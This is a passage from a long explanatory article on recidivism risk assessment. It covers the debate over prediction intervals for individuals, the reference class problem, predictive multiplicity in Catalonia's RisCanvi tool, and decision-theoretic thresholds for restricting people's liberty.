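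That comparison is misleading because the other 55% of studies include ties, and a tie is no reason to prefer the clinician. The result is also hard to reconcile with their original conclusion, because these studies test methods by checking predictions about particular people. If group data were meaningless for individuals, formulas built from such data could hardly have beaten experienced clinicians in nearly half of the studies.

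### Two further attempts

Two of the three, Cooke and Michie, then used logistic regression, which they had named as the proper method, in an analysis of 255 offenders published in 2010. They had each person's score on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), an assessment of traits such as callousness and impulsivity, and a record of whether the person had returned to prison for violence.

Cooke (2010), in *More prejudicial than probative?*, explained the reasoning to Scottish lawyers by asking them to guess, from his height, the weight of the next man to enter the court. For a Scottish man 1.7 metres tall, the best guess is 78 kg, but 95% of such men weigh between 61 and 95 kg. Cooke argued that if weight is so hard to predict from height, nobody should expect to predict a person's behaviour precisely years ahead.

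Cooke also described a Glasgow case in which a social worker used Risk Matrix 2000 to assess a 19-year-old student accused of a sexual offence. This British tool uses a few facts about age, criminal record and victims. It rated the student "high risk", with a 26% chance of sexual reoffending within five years. A psychologist had called the student low risk, and the sheriff hearing the case contacted Cooke. Cooke gave a confidence interval of 19% to 34% for the 26% figure and a prediction interval of 2% to 88% for the student. Wilson's formula with *n* = 1 produces almost the same range for the student.

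The method works for predicting weight from height, but it does not carry over to reoffending. The prediction interval for weight has almost the same formula as the one for women's heights in Starr's example. Its width comes mostly from *σ*, which measures how far the weights of men of the same height typically are from their average. Every man has a weight, so researchers can calculate *σ* from the data.

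Cooke and Michie used the same formula in logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of reoffending. The odds are the chance that someone reoffends divided by the chance that they do not. They then converted the ends of the range back into probabilities. Imrey and Dawid explained that this method fails because researchers cannot observe a person's log odds. The record shows only whether each person reoffended, so there is no spread of individual values around the regression line for *σ* to measure.

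Cooke made a better objection to the student's score, one that does not depend on margins of error. Three facts had produced the rating of high risk. The student was under 25, had never lived with a partner for two years, and had not met the victim before the offence, although the two had been in contact by phone for weeks. Few 19-year-old students have lived with anyone for two years, so not having done so probably reveals much less about a student than about an older prisoner, and the developers of Risk Matrix 2000 had worked from prisoners' records. The 26% may be the wrong group rate for someone like this student. A follow-up study of young first offenders could test this.

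In 2013, Hart and Cooke used logistic regression to build a small risk tool from data on 90 Canadian sex offenders, who were scored on four parts of the Sexual Violence Risk-20 and followed for an average of 4.2 years. Sixteen were investigated for, charged with or convicted of another sexual offence. Hart and Cooke calculated a risk estimate and a 95% range for each offender. The ranges overlapped completely within the high-risk third and within the low-risk remainder, and almost completely between the two groups. Mossman quotes their conclusion that such tools cannot estimate one person's probability of violence "with any reasonable degree of precision or certainty".

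Unlike the earlier ranges, these are valid confidence intervals, but Imrey and Dawid showed from the published computer code that they are intervals for a group rate, the rate among offenders with a particular set of scores. They are wide because 16 reoffenders are too few to support an equation with four predictors. The VRAG's developers had 192 reoffenders and Static-99's had 272. Imrey and Dawid suggested rerunning the code with each offender counted ten times, then a hundred times, which makes the ranges narrower. Copying offenders adds no real information, but the narrowing shows that the width depends on the size of the sample.

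Harris, Lowenkamp and Hilton (2015), in *Evidence for Risk Estimate Precision*, tested the same point with real data from up to 26,642 offenders assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. They found that the risk estimates for scores become precise when the sample is large enough.

Nicholas Scurich and Richard John had meanwhile proposed replacing these ranges with credible intervals. A credible interval has a stated probability of containing the unknown quantity, given the data and an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, report a credible interval of 38% to 50%, based on a meta-analysis, for the probability of reoffending among people with a PCL-R score of 25. Like the confidence intervals, it describes the rate among people with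 that score.

The claim about individuals outlived these replies. The 2007 article has 323 citations in the Scopus database, according to Glasgow Caledonian University's research records. Olver and colleagues were answering a statement by twelve experts who opposed using the PCL-R to predict serious prison violence in death penalty cases, and who had repeated the argument that group data cannot support predictions about individuals. The argument had also entered legal textbooks. (One of the co-authors with Olver, Robert Hare, created the PCL-R and receives royalties from its sale.)

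### How many groups the VRAG can separate

Hart and colleagues also objected to the group ranges, and this objection does not depend on setting *n* to 1. Because the ranges for neighbouring categories of the VRAG overlap, they concluded that the tool's nine categories distinguish only three groups: low (categories 1 to 4), moderate (5 to 7) and high (8 and 9). By the same reasoning, Static-99 distinguishes only two.

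Two categories' ranges can overlap even when their rates differ by more than chance would easily explain. The ranges for categories 5 and 7 overlap slightly, at 44%, but their rates are 35% and 55%. If the two categories had the same underlying rate, samples of this size would differ that much less than once in a hundred times. Imrey and Dawid noted that requiring two separate 95% ranges not to overlap is a stricter test than checking whether two rates differ, and suggested that 80% ranges would be reasonable for judging differences by overlap.

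They also criticised the treatment of each category as if the others did not exist. The rate of violence climbs steadily from category 1 to category 9, so the people in categories 4 and 6 provide some information about category 5. Imrey and Dawid fitted a single logistic curve through all nine categories, which narrowed most of the ranges:

| VRAG category | Observed rate | 95% range, each category alone | 95% range, single curve | 80% range, single curve |
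|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0–26% | 2–6% | 3–5% |
| 2 | 8% | 4–17% | 5–10% | 5–9% |
| 3 | 12% | 7–20% | 9–16% | 10–14% |
| 4 | 17% | 11–25% | 16–24% | 17–22% |
| 5 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% | 28–34% |
| 6 | 44% | 34–54% | 40–51% | 42–49% |
| 7 | 55% | 44–66% | 53–67% | 56–65% |
| 8 | 76% | 58–88% | 66–80% | 68–78% |
| 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 76–89% | 79–88% |

With the single curve and 95% ranges, they counted five distinct groups on the VRAG and four on Static-99. The ranges for VRAG categories 4, 5 and 6 no longer overlap one another, although those for categories 3 and 4 meet at 16%. With 80% ranges, the only overlap among the nine VRAG categories is a tiny one between the lowest two.

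The curve's extra precision depends on the assumption that the log odds of violence rise by the same amount from each category to the next. If that is wrong, the narrow ranges will be in the wrong places. The VRAG data fit the curve fairly well, but in category 5 the observed rate is at the very top of the 95% range and above the 80% range. The Static-99 data are less orderly, since men who scored 0 reoffended more often (13%) than men who scored 1 (7%). There is strong evidence that both tools separate higher-risk from lower-risk groups, but the number of groups they can distinguish depends on how smoothly one assumes risk rises with score.

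### The errors that remain

The critics did not deny that group rates can be imprecise. All nine people in the top VRAG category were violent again, but that result is compatible with a true rate of 70%. Imrey and Dawid also warned that a range tends to be too narrow when developers calculate it from the same data they used to choose and weight the items. Larger studies and new samples can reduce both problems.

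Scoring mistakes are a source of error that is harder to deal with. Cooke and Michie had argued that assessors make mistakes, so a defendant's category may be wrong. Imrey and Dawid replied that assessors made similar mistakes when the developers collected their data, so the published rates already allow for them. That is true as long as people score defendants in court about as accurately as researchers scored the original sample.

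Evaluators in contested hearings may not agree on a defendant's score. Olver and colleagues cite a study of American hearings on confining sex offenders after their sentences, in which prosecution evaluators gave higher PCL-R scores than defence evaluators, by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation on Static-99, which leaves less to judgment. A defendant's category can thus depend on which side hired the evaluator, and the published rates do not account for this.

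Mossman rejected the argument from confidence intervals but accepted that people with the same score on a tool reoffend at different rates in different populations, even where the tool ranks people equally well. A precise rate for patients in Ontario in past decades may therefore be wrong for a defendant in Glasgow, and the correct rate would still not show whether that defendant will reoffend.

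## Whether a person has an individual risk to be estimated

Researchers can correct a group rate that comes from too few people or from the wrong population. A critic can still object that the correct rate for Owen Pratt's group, 58.9%, is not Pratt's own probability of reoffending. This version of premise 2 assumes that Pratt has such a probability.

### What an individual risk could be

A coin's 50% chance of heads is easy to explain because anyone can toss the coin again. Pratt will live through the three years after this release only once, and he will either reoffend or not, so his probability of reoffending needs some other explanation.

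Imrey and Dawid sketch a model of violence that gives "individual risk" a meaning. Each person can take a certain amount of provocation before turning violent, and this limit varies from day to day with health, drinking and much else. Provocations arrive partly at random. A person commits violence within three years if a provocation exceeds their limit on the day it occurs, and their individual risk is the share of their possible futures in which they commit violence within that period. However, nobody can observe the futures that did not occur.

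Most of the definitions that the statistician Dawid (2018) surveys in *On Individual Risk* have similar trouble. Dawid finds the idea of averaging over imagined reruns of history "closer to science fiction than to real science". Some philosophers treat a probability as a propensity, a disposition in the person like the disposition of arsenic to kill, but they give little guidance on how to measure it except by counting what happens in a group. Others treat a probability as personal, meaning the odds at which someone would bet on the event. Those odds are easy to find out, but they depend on who is betting and what that person knows. Two members of a parole board could hold different probabilities for Pratt without either making a mistake.

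A critic might define Pratt's real risk as the rate among people who match him in every relevant respect, which Dawid calls "deep" risk. This definition requires the rate to settle at a stable figure as researchers add more facts about Pratt, and Dawid sees no reason why it should. Nobody could check whether it does, because eventually only Pratt would match. The rate might also settle at an unhelpful value. Someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air could perhaps predict a coin toss with certainty. If people are predictable in the same way, Pratt's deep risk is 0 or 1, and finding it would mean knowing what he will do.

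### One man in several classes

Unless researchers match Pratt in every respect, they have to choose which facts to match him on. A puzzle from the philosophy of legal evidence shows that this choice can change the answer a great deal. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a version in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. One attendee, Alfred, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout.

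| Class that includes Alfred | People | Did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 990 (99%) |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Each figure is an accurate rate for a class that Alfred belongs to. The obvious remedy is a narrower class, but Alfred is the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo, so no record exists for that class apart from his own. (These particular numbers do give him away. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer was both, and that must be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the table would look almost the same and nothing would settle the question.)

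The reference class is the set of people whose record supplies the probability, and the reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing that set. The problem arises for Pratt, who belongs both to the class of all men in the federal prison system, whose rate was 46.8%, and to his risk category, whose rate was 58.9%. The risk category seems the better choice because it lies entirely inside the larger class and uses more information. But Pratt also belongs to the class of men convicted of fraud, and perhaps to the class of men with a job waiting. These classes overlap with his risk category, and neither contains it or lies inside it.

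In the 1860s, the logician John Venn raised the problem of which class to use. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, later gave the standard advice to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Some writers go further and claim, as a matter of fairness, that a defendant has a right to the narrowest class. The advice fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, as with Canadians and scouts. Its two aims also conflict, because a narrower class resembles the person more but contains fewer people.

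Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises in important versions of every major interpretation of probability, not only those based on frequencies. Someone who thinks of probability as a reasonable degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide which facts the belief should take into account. Hájek concluded that the basic kind of probability is conditional. On that view, a man of fifty has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is English and has tuberculosis, and another given some different description, but none that is independent of any description. Similarly, 58.9% would be the probability that Pratt reoffends given that he is in PATTERN's medium category.

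Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson applied the problem to the courts in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). They discussed Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose federal sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on earlier, undetected trips. The prosecution estimated the amount from what customs officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Colyvan and his colleagues objected that Shonubi also belonged to many other classes, and that the statistics gave no reason to prefer this one.

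### Two populations that produce the same record

The reference class problem leaves open the possibility that Pratt has an individual risk and researchers haven't found the right class. Imrey and Dawid showed that the usual follow-up studies could not reveal such risks even if they existed.

Suppose that 60% of the men with a certain score reoffend. Imrey and Dawid describe two very large populations that would both have this rate. In one, every man has a 60% risk, and chance decides what each of them does. In the other, 60% of the men are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. Individual risks could hardly differ more than they do between these two populations. Researchers pick two men at random and record whether each reoffends:

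| Reoffenders among the two men | Everyone has a 60% risk | 60% certain to reoffend, 40% certain not to |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| One | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |
| None | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

In the population with equal risks, chance affects what happens to the men after the researchers pick them, while in the population with fixed fates it affects only which men are picked. The probabilities multiply in the same way, so any given result is as likely in one population as in the other. This is true with 200 men or 20,000, and for any mixture of risks that averages 60%. A bigger study estimates the 60% more precisely but provides no information about how the risks vary around it.

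The populations would look different if researchers could observe each man several times. Over five comparable periods, a man with a fixed fate would do the same thing every time. In the population with equal risks, only about 9% of the men would have the same result in all five periods (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Doctors can use this method for migraines and epileptic seizures, because they see the same patient in many similar periods. Imrey and Dawid mention a project that came close to this for violence, in which researchers held weekly interviews with 132 mentally ill people at high risk. But a parole board can't release the same prisoner five times from the same starting point, so recidivism researchers are like a tester who may flip each coin from the two faulty machines only once.

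Extra facts about people can show that members of a group have different risks. If men with a job waiting reoffended at 40% and the others at 70%, they could not all have had the same risk. PATTERN's reviewers found a difference of this kind when they compared racial groups with the same score, so there is some evidence that men with the same score do not all have the same risk. But splitting a group only produces smaller groups, and no amount of such data could show that everyone in one of them had the same risk.

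Follow-up data therefore can neither support nor refute a critic's claim that Pratt's true risk is far from 59%. The same is true of the claim that 59% is the true risk of every man in the category, and of a psychologist's estimate, after interviewing Pratt, that his risk is 20%. Imrey and Dawid still allow that individual risk can be a useful concept, but they object to attempts to estimate it from data that contain no information about it.

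### From group to individual, and from individual to group

Dawid asks when someone may use a group's rate as the probability for one of its members. If probabilities are long-run frequencies, all the cases must be repeated trials under identical conditions, as tosses of one coin roughly are. People do not meet this requirement.

To apply a group's rate to one case, a person who thinks of probabilities as betting odds needs only to have no reason to distinguish between the cases, so that swapping any two would not change their odds. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must believe that it has some long-run rate and, on learning that rate, must adopt it as the probability for each case.

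New information can make a person no longer exchangeable with the rest of a group. In Dawid's example, someone who knows nothing about the students in a class can use the overall failure rate as the probability that one of them, Karl, will fail. Once they learn that Karl is especially bright, they can no longer do so, although the overall rate is as accurate as before. Similarly, a parole board that knows only Pratt's score can reasonably use 58.9%, but if it has also read a letter from a cousin offering him a job, it needs some reason to treat him as interchangeable with the others.

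Karl's own record does not settle his risk of failing statistics, even though it concerns only him. He could have one failure rate across all his other examinations and another across repeated attempts at statistics, while the other students have a third rate on the statistics paper. Someone who regards the relevant cases as exchangeable can defend any of these rates as Karl's risk.

A person may have no long-run rate of offending that is fixed in advance. Dawid illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one green ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is a half. The share of red draws eventually settles at a figure that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the early draws largely decide it. Two identical urns might settle at 20% and 90%. Dawid relates this to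 criminal careers, because each new offence may make further offences more likely. If so, a person's lifetime record partly reflects early luck, and even a complete record would not reveal a risk they had from the start.

Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster who gives every individual a probability, by whatever method, and checking those forecasts against what happens. A weather forecaster who says 50% every day, in a place where it rains exactly every other day, passes the usual test of calibration because it rains on half of the days given a 50% forecast. But on the odd-numbered days alone, it rains either every time or never. Dawid therefore requires forecasts to match the outcomes in every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days.

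Dawid proved that if two forecasters work from the same information and both meet this requirement, the difference between their forecasts shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Group frequencies therefore almost determine the individual probabilities, given that information. To meet the requirement, a forecaster who knows only each person's VRAG category must give everyone in a category that category's rate, which is about 35% in category 5. For that forecaster, the individual risk and the individualised risk are the same.

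A forecaster who knows only a few facts about the people in a group might put each of them at 40% risk. A forecaster with more information might put some at 10% and others at 70%, with an average of 40% across the group. Neither is wrong, because each probability is relative to the information the forecaster has. Dawid adds that anyone who has the fuller information should use it.

The two forecasters agree only in the long run, so either could change the figure for any one person and still pass every test. The tests therefore do not determine a probability for Pratt. There is also no general method that guarantees forecasts good enough to pass. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains a problematic idea, and says that nobody should judge forecasts by how close they come to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!"

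If a parole board asked about a prisoner called Cain, Dawid would still state the odds, taking account of everything known about Cain and people like him, and invite others to judge the figure by how well similar forecasts had turned out. Forecasts that use many details are hard to check this way. A legislature might therefore prefer forecasts based on a short list of facts set by law, and let the prisoner appeal on the ground that the list omitted something important. Dawid sees risk tools as attempts to do this.

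Showing that a score is calibrated does not settle which characteristics should define a defendant's reference class. Developers often check that a score is calibrated within each group, for example among both Black and white defendants, and then say that a given score means the same thing for a defendant of either race. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this assumes a solution to the reference class problem, since it treats the rate in one chosen class as the probability for each member. Anyone who had a solution could look up each person's rate in the right class and would not need to check calibration within groups.

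If premise 2 means that the tool misses Pratt's true risk, Dawid's analysis weakens it, because Pratt may not have a true individual risk. The premise is much stronger if it means that the tool ignores relevant facts about Pratt. Researchers can test this version by recording those facts and checking whether they improve the forecasts.

### Probabilities as model predictions

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. Even the probabilities of a dice game fit this description, because the player ignores the table and the croupier, represents the dice as perfectly symmetrical and calculates from that symmetry.

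On this account, choosing a reference class is only one part of choosing a method. Two insurers can put the same man in the same class and still give him different chances of reaching 61 if they use different mortality tables. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". There is no correct class to discover, and people should choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to them.

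Höltgen applies this to an example of Dawid's. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a testing company, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes have a risk of up to 87% by the age of 70. Dawid asked whether Jolie was right to treat this as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was right, as long as she understood that the risk depended on a model, as every probability does.

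This removes the need to find a true class, but a court still has to decide which sets of cases matter, and people may reasonably disagree. A prison service might want good forecasts across all its prisoners, while Pratt might want good forecasts for men with a job waiting. A method can forecast well across all prisoners and still overestimate the risk of everyone in Pratt's position. Höltgen also accepts that a method's good record is less reassuring when someone faces only a few decisions with very high stakes, such as a choice of cancer treatment. A prisoner with one parole hearing is in a similar situation.

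### When equally accurate models disagree

If probabilities depend on models, then two good models may give the same person different probabilities. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) reviewed how valid medical methods that use different risk factors can produce very different risks for the same patient. Researchers now call this predictive multiplicity. For a defendant, it is the reference class problem in practice, because the result may depend on which of several equally good models the state bought.

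Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when models make predictions about many people. Suppose one model gives a set of 1,000 prisoners an average risk of 30% and another gives them 60%. However many reoffend, at least one model will be wrong about this set. If 580 do, the developers of the 30% model can raise its figures for these prisoners. If 450 do, both models need correcting. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) relies on the fact that data can prove a model wrong about a large group even though nobody can measure one person's probability. By repeating the process, developers can remove any large disagreement about a large share of the population, but they cannot do this for Pratt alone because there is no group whose outcomes they can count.

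The argument concerns estimated probabilities, but officials often act on labels. If two models estimate a man's risk at 49% and 51%, a 50% threshold puts him in different categories, so multiplicity can persist near thresholds even when the models' estimates are close.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens with data from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009. RisCanvi estimates risk from 43 facts about a prisoner and sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Judges may consider the result in parole decisions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. In 39% of them, the person returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

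They used RisCanvi's 43 facts to build new points systems with whole-number weights, much like PATTERN's, and did not test RisCanvi itself for multiplicity. They collected 78 systems that were about equally accurate on the data used to build them and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They applied all 78 to the 1,881 people released in 2019.

Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, and at least one differed on the remaining 30% or so. Most people in that 30% had scores close to the cut-off for predicting reoffending. The models agreed this often even though the weights they gave to particular facts varied widely.

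Equally accurate models can agree much less often than these did. When two models disagree on a yes/no prediction, one of them must be wrong, so how often they disagree depends on whether they misjudge the same people. By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of their points systems, could agree as little as 54% of the time. The Catalan models agreed far more often because they mostly misjudged the same people.

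Singh and Castillo proposed a simple rule for the remaining disagreements, which is to give each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. In effect, a person counts as a likely recidivist only if all the models say so. They defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and they compare it to a built-in appeal, because prisoners seldom have the means to show that another model would have treated them better. These were the results for people released in 2019:

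| Method | Correct predictions | Non-recidivists classed as recidivists | Recidivists classed as non-recidivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One new points system (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi's 71.5% accuracy is about what a tool would get by predicting that nobody would return to prison, since only 29% of the people released in 2019 did. RisCanvi predicted that few would return, and it missed more than four in five of those who did. Averaging the success rates for recidivists and non-recidivists gives a fairer comparison. On that measure, RisCanvi gets 55.3%, the lowest-score rule gets 70.6%, and guessing would get 50%.

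Compared with a single new points system, the rule would have wrongly classed about 200 fewer people as recidivists, but it would have missed nearly 80 more people who did return to prison. Part of its advantage comes from a gap in the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the five years of follow-up had not ended by the start of 2019, so the data included the people already known to have returned to prison but none of the others. About 55% of the releases in the training data ended in a return to prison, compared with 29% in 2019, so models built on them would tend to overestimate risk. The rule partly corrects for this by taking the lowest score. Singh and Castillo reply that any tool built from recent releases will have the same gap in its data.

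Earlier studies found more disagreement. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) and Cooper and colleagues (2024), both cited by Singh and Castillo, reported substantial multiplicity on standard research datasets, including the records of defendants scored by COMPAS. Differences in method may explain some of the contrast. Cooper and colleagues compared models trained on different samples of the data, while the Catalan models all learned from the same records. Singh and Castillo also required their models to have similar error rates across groups and did not allow any adverse fact to lower a score. They suggest that these requirements may have ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed.

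For about seven in ten of the people released in 2019, all 78 models the prison service might have chosen gave the same label. For the others, the choice of model could have decided the label, and they could fairly complain that it was partly an accident of design. More people may have this complaint, because the search found only some of the models that would have been accurate enough. Singh and Castillo left open whether an equally acceptable model outside the 78 would have reversed the prediction for a given prisoner.

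## Deciding about one person from a group's rate

A parole board that accepts 59% as Owen Pratt's risk of reoffending still has to decide whether to release him. Premise 3, which requires a precise estimate, may mean that it is irrational to act on a figure so loosely tied to the individual. Games of chance are a good test of that claim, because the players know only the odds.

### Revolvers and pennies

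In an example that Starr quotes, the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl imagined a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and will pull the trigger once. He can choose between a revolver with five live rounds and one empty chamber, and another with one live round and five empty chambers. Grove and Meehl asked whether anyone would be indifferent between the guns, on the grounds that the odds don't matter because a single turn involves no group.

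A prisoner who must play one turn of Russian roulette would choose a gun with a 17% chance of death over one with an 83% chance. Yet the 95% prediction interval for a single turn is 0 to 1 for both guns, where 0 is survival and 1 is death. A prisoner who insisted on a narrower interval before acting would have no reason to prefer either gun.

Mossman built a longer example from the VRAG's figures. Two sisters, Mary and Kathy, inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether a penny drawn from one of the jars came from the Denver mint. For each draw, one sister names the price of a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver penny and nothing otherwise. The other then decides whether to buy the ticket or sell it.

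Suppose a fifth of the pennies in a jar are from Denver, and a ticket pays $1 if the next penny drawn is from Denver. The ticket is worth 20 cents on average. Mary sets its price, and Kathy chooses whether to buy or sell. At 25 cents, Kathy can sell and gain five cents on average, and at 15 cents she can buy and gain the same. Mary can protect herself only by setting the price to match her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies, which is also her probability that the next penny is from Denver.

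After 618 draws, the sisters' results matched the nine VRAG categories exactly. Jar 4 had produced 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, so Mary priced its tickets at 17 cents. Jar 1 had produced none in 11 draws, and Jar 9 had produced nine in nine. So few draws could not show that a jar held only one kind of penny, so Mary's method prices those tickets at about 4 cents and 95 cents instead of nothing and a dollar. Kathy had heard from a relative that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from year to year, so she used all nine jars to estimate each one. She thought Mary's price for Jar 4 was too low and would gladly have bought tickets at that price.

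A friend objects that the sisters cannot predict any particular penny. They reply that they aren't trying to, and only have to set a price and decide how to bet. Every penny in the jar already has its mint mark or lacks one, much like a population in which each man's fate is fixed, but 17 cents is still a reasonable price for someone who knows only which jar the penny came from. Mossman also gives the example of a 50-year-old man who learns that half the people with his diagnosis die within five years. That information is very useful to him if he is considering an annuity that pays nothing until he is 65.

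### The threshold rule

The sisters' stakes were in money, so the fair price followed directly from the probability. A court also has to weigh two kinds of error. A false positive is a person whom the court restricts although he would not have offended, and a false negative is a person whom it leaves free and who offends. Write *F* for the cost of a false positive, *M* for the cost of a false negative (a missed offender), and *p* for the estimated probability that this person will offend if left free. The expected costs are:

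- restricting the person: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- leaving the person free: *p* × *M*

Restriction is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first. Rearranging *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F* gives the rule:

restrict if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing an offender is ten times as bad as restricting a harmless person, it is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the reverse is true, it is about 91%. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, credits the rule to Kaplan, who applied it to criminal trials in 1967. Kaplan assumed that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which gives a 91% standard for conviction.

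The rule requires an estimate of *p*, but the estimate need not be precise for the individual. Suppose that half the men in Pratt's category had a 30% risk of reoffending and the other half had an 88% risk. Of 100 such men, 59 would reoffend, 15 from the first half and 44 from the second. Holding all 100 would produce 41 errors and releasing them all would produce 59, so a board that thinks the two errors equally bad would do better to hold them. The totals would be the same if every man had a 59% risk. Mossman and Sellke therefore argued that unspecified differences between people in a category should not affect a rational decision-maker's choices.

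If the board could tell the two halves apart, it would release the first and hold the second, and would make only 21 errors. The variation hidden inside a category is therefore a good reason to look for more information about Pratt, but it doesn't justify ignoring the 59% when the board has nothing better.

### When uncertainty about the rate matters

Mossman and Sellke explained that the margin of error around a group's rate affects a decision only when the threshold lies inside the group's confidence interval. If the threshold lies outside, the board can be reasonably sure that knowing the true rate would not change its decision. Pratt's category has an interval of 57.9% to 59.9%, so sampling error is irrelevant to any threshold below 57% or above 60%.

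The intervals are much wider in the VRAG's original data. With a threshold of 50%, only the rates for categories 6 (34% to 54%) and 7 (44% to 66%) could be either above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 30%, this is true only of category 5 (27% to 44%).

Mossman and Sellke wrote that, even in the doubtful categories, it is sensible to act on the side of the threshold where the estimate falls. Category 6 has an observed rate of 44%, so with a threshold of 50% the board would release its members. If the true rate were 54%, releasing 100 of them would produce eight more errors than restricting them (54 against 46). If the true rate were 34%, restricting them would produce 32 more errors than releasing them (66 against 34). Both rates are about equally plausible given the data, so the board does better to follow the estimate.

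### The rule applied to the VRAG

The hospital had released all 618 VRAG patients, so we can count the errors a given threshold would have produced. The table assumes that restriction would have prevented all violence by the people restricted.

| Assumed costs | Threshold | People restricted | Restricted, but would not have been violent | Left free and violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false negative is ten times as bad | 9% | 536 | 350 | 6 |
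| A false negative is a little over twice as bad | 30% | 324 | 169 | 37 |
| Both errors are equally bad | 50% | 112 | 40 | 120 |
| A false positive is ten times as bad | 91% | 9 | 0 | 183 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% restricts 212 more people, of whom 83 were violent after their release and 129 were not. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the lower threshold is a mistake, because it raises the number of errors from 160 to 206. If a false negative is two and a third times as bad as a false positive, which is the ratio that yields a threshold of 30%, the lower threshold reduces the weighted total of errors from 320 to about 255, counting each false positive as 1.

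The forecasts are the same in every row. A critic who objects to restricting 169 harmless people to stop 155 violent ones is disputing the value placed on their liberty, and a more precise estimate of each category's rate would not answer that objection. The VRAG would probably make somewhat more errors on new patients than the table shows, because its developers chose its items using these same 618 people.

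### What the errors cost

Statistics cannot determine *F* and *M*, and people disagree widely about them. Jellema describes a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when they were needed, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under the threshold rule, these answers imply a threshold above 99% for the patients and 12.5% for the psychiatrists. In another study, judges were asked how likely violence had to be before they would order a short involuntary commitment, and their answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

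The relative seriousness of confining someone needlessly and failing to confine someone dangerous also varies from case to case. Jellema contrasts three days of confinement to prevent a killing with two years of confinement to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unharmed. It seems reasonable to treat failing to confine as ten times worse in the first case and needless confinement as ten times worse in the second, so one legal standard might have to cover probability thresholds from 9% to 91%.

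Jellema then tries to set a threshold for an imaginary sanction of up to two years in a treatment facility for repeat violent offenders. Jellema first treats a false negative as ten times as bad as a false positive, which gives a threshold of about 10%. Jellema rejects this as far too low and treats a false positive as nearly as bad as a false negative, which gives about 50%. The method is to adjust the weights on the two errors and the threshold until both seem acceptable. This makes the assumptions visible, so that others can dispute them, but the formula does not settle the threshold, because Jellema's idea of a reasonable threshold helped to determine the weights.

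Kaplan's rule also assumes that confining someone who would have offended does no harm. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, reject this assumption for people awaiting trial. Pretrial detention is not punishment, so the state cannot say that detainees deserve what they lose, and they lose as much whether or not they would have committed a crime.

Counting that loss raises the threshold. Let *D* be the harm that confinement does to anyone confined, and *H* the harm of the crime it might prevent. Confinement always causes *D* and prevents *H* with probability *p*, so it does more good than harm only if *p* > *D* ÷ *H*. If the crime is twice as bad as the confinement, Kaplan's rule gives a threshold of 33% and the stricter rule gives 50%. Among the VRAG patients, 324 people would be restricted under the first threshold and 112 under the second. If the confinement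 is as bad as the crime, the threshold is 100%, and no forecast could justify the confinement.

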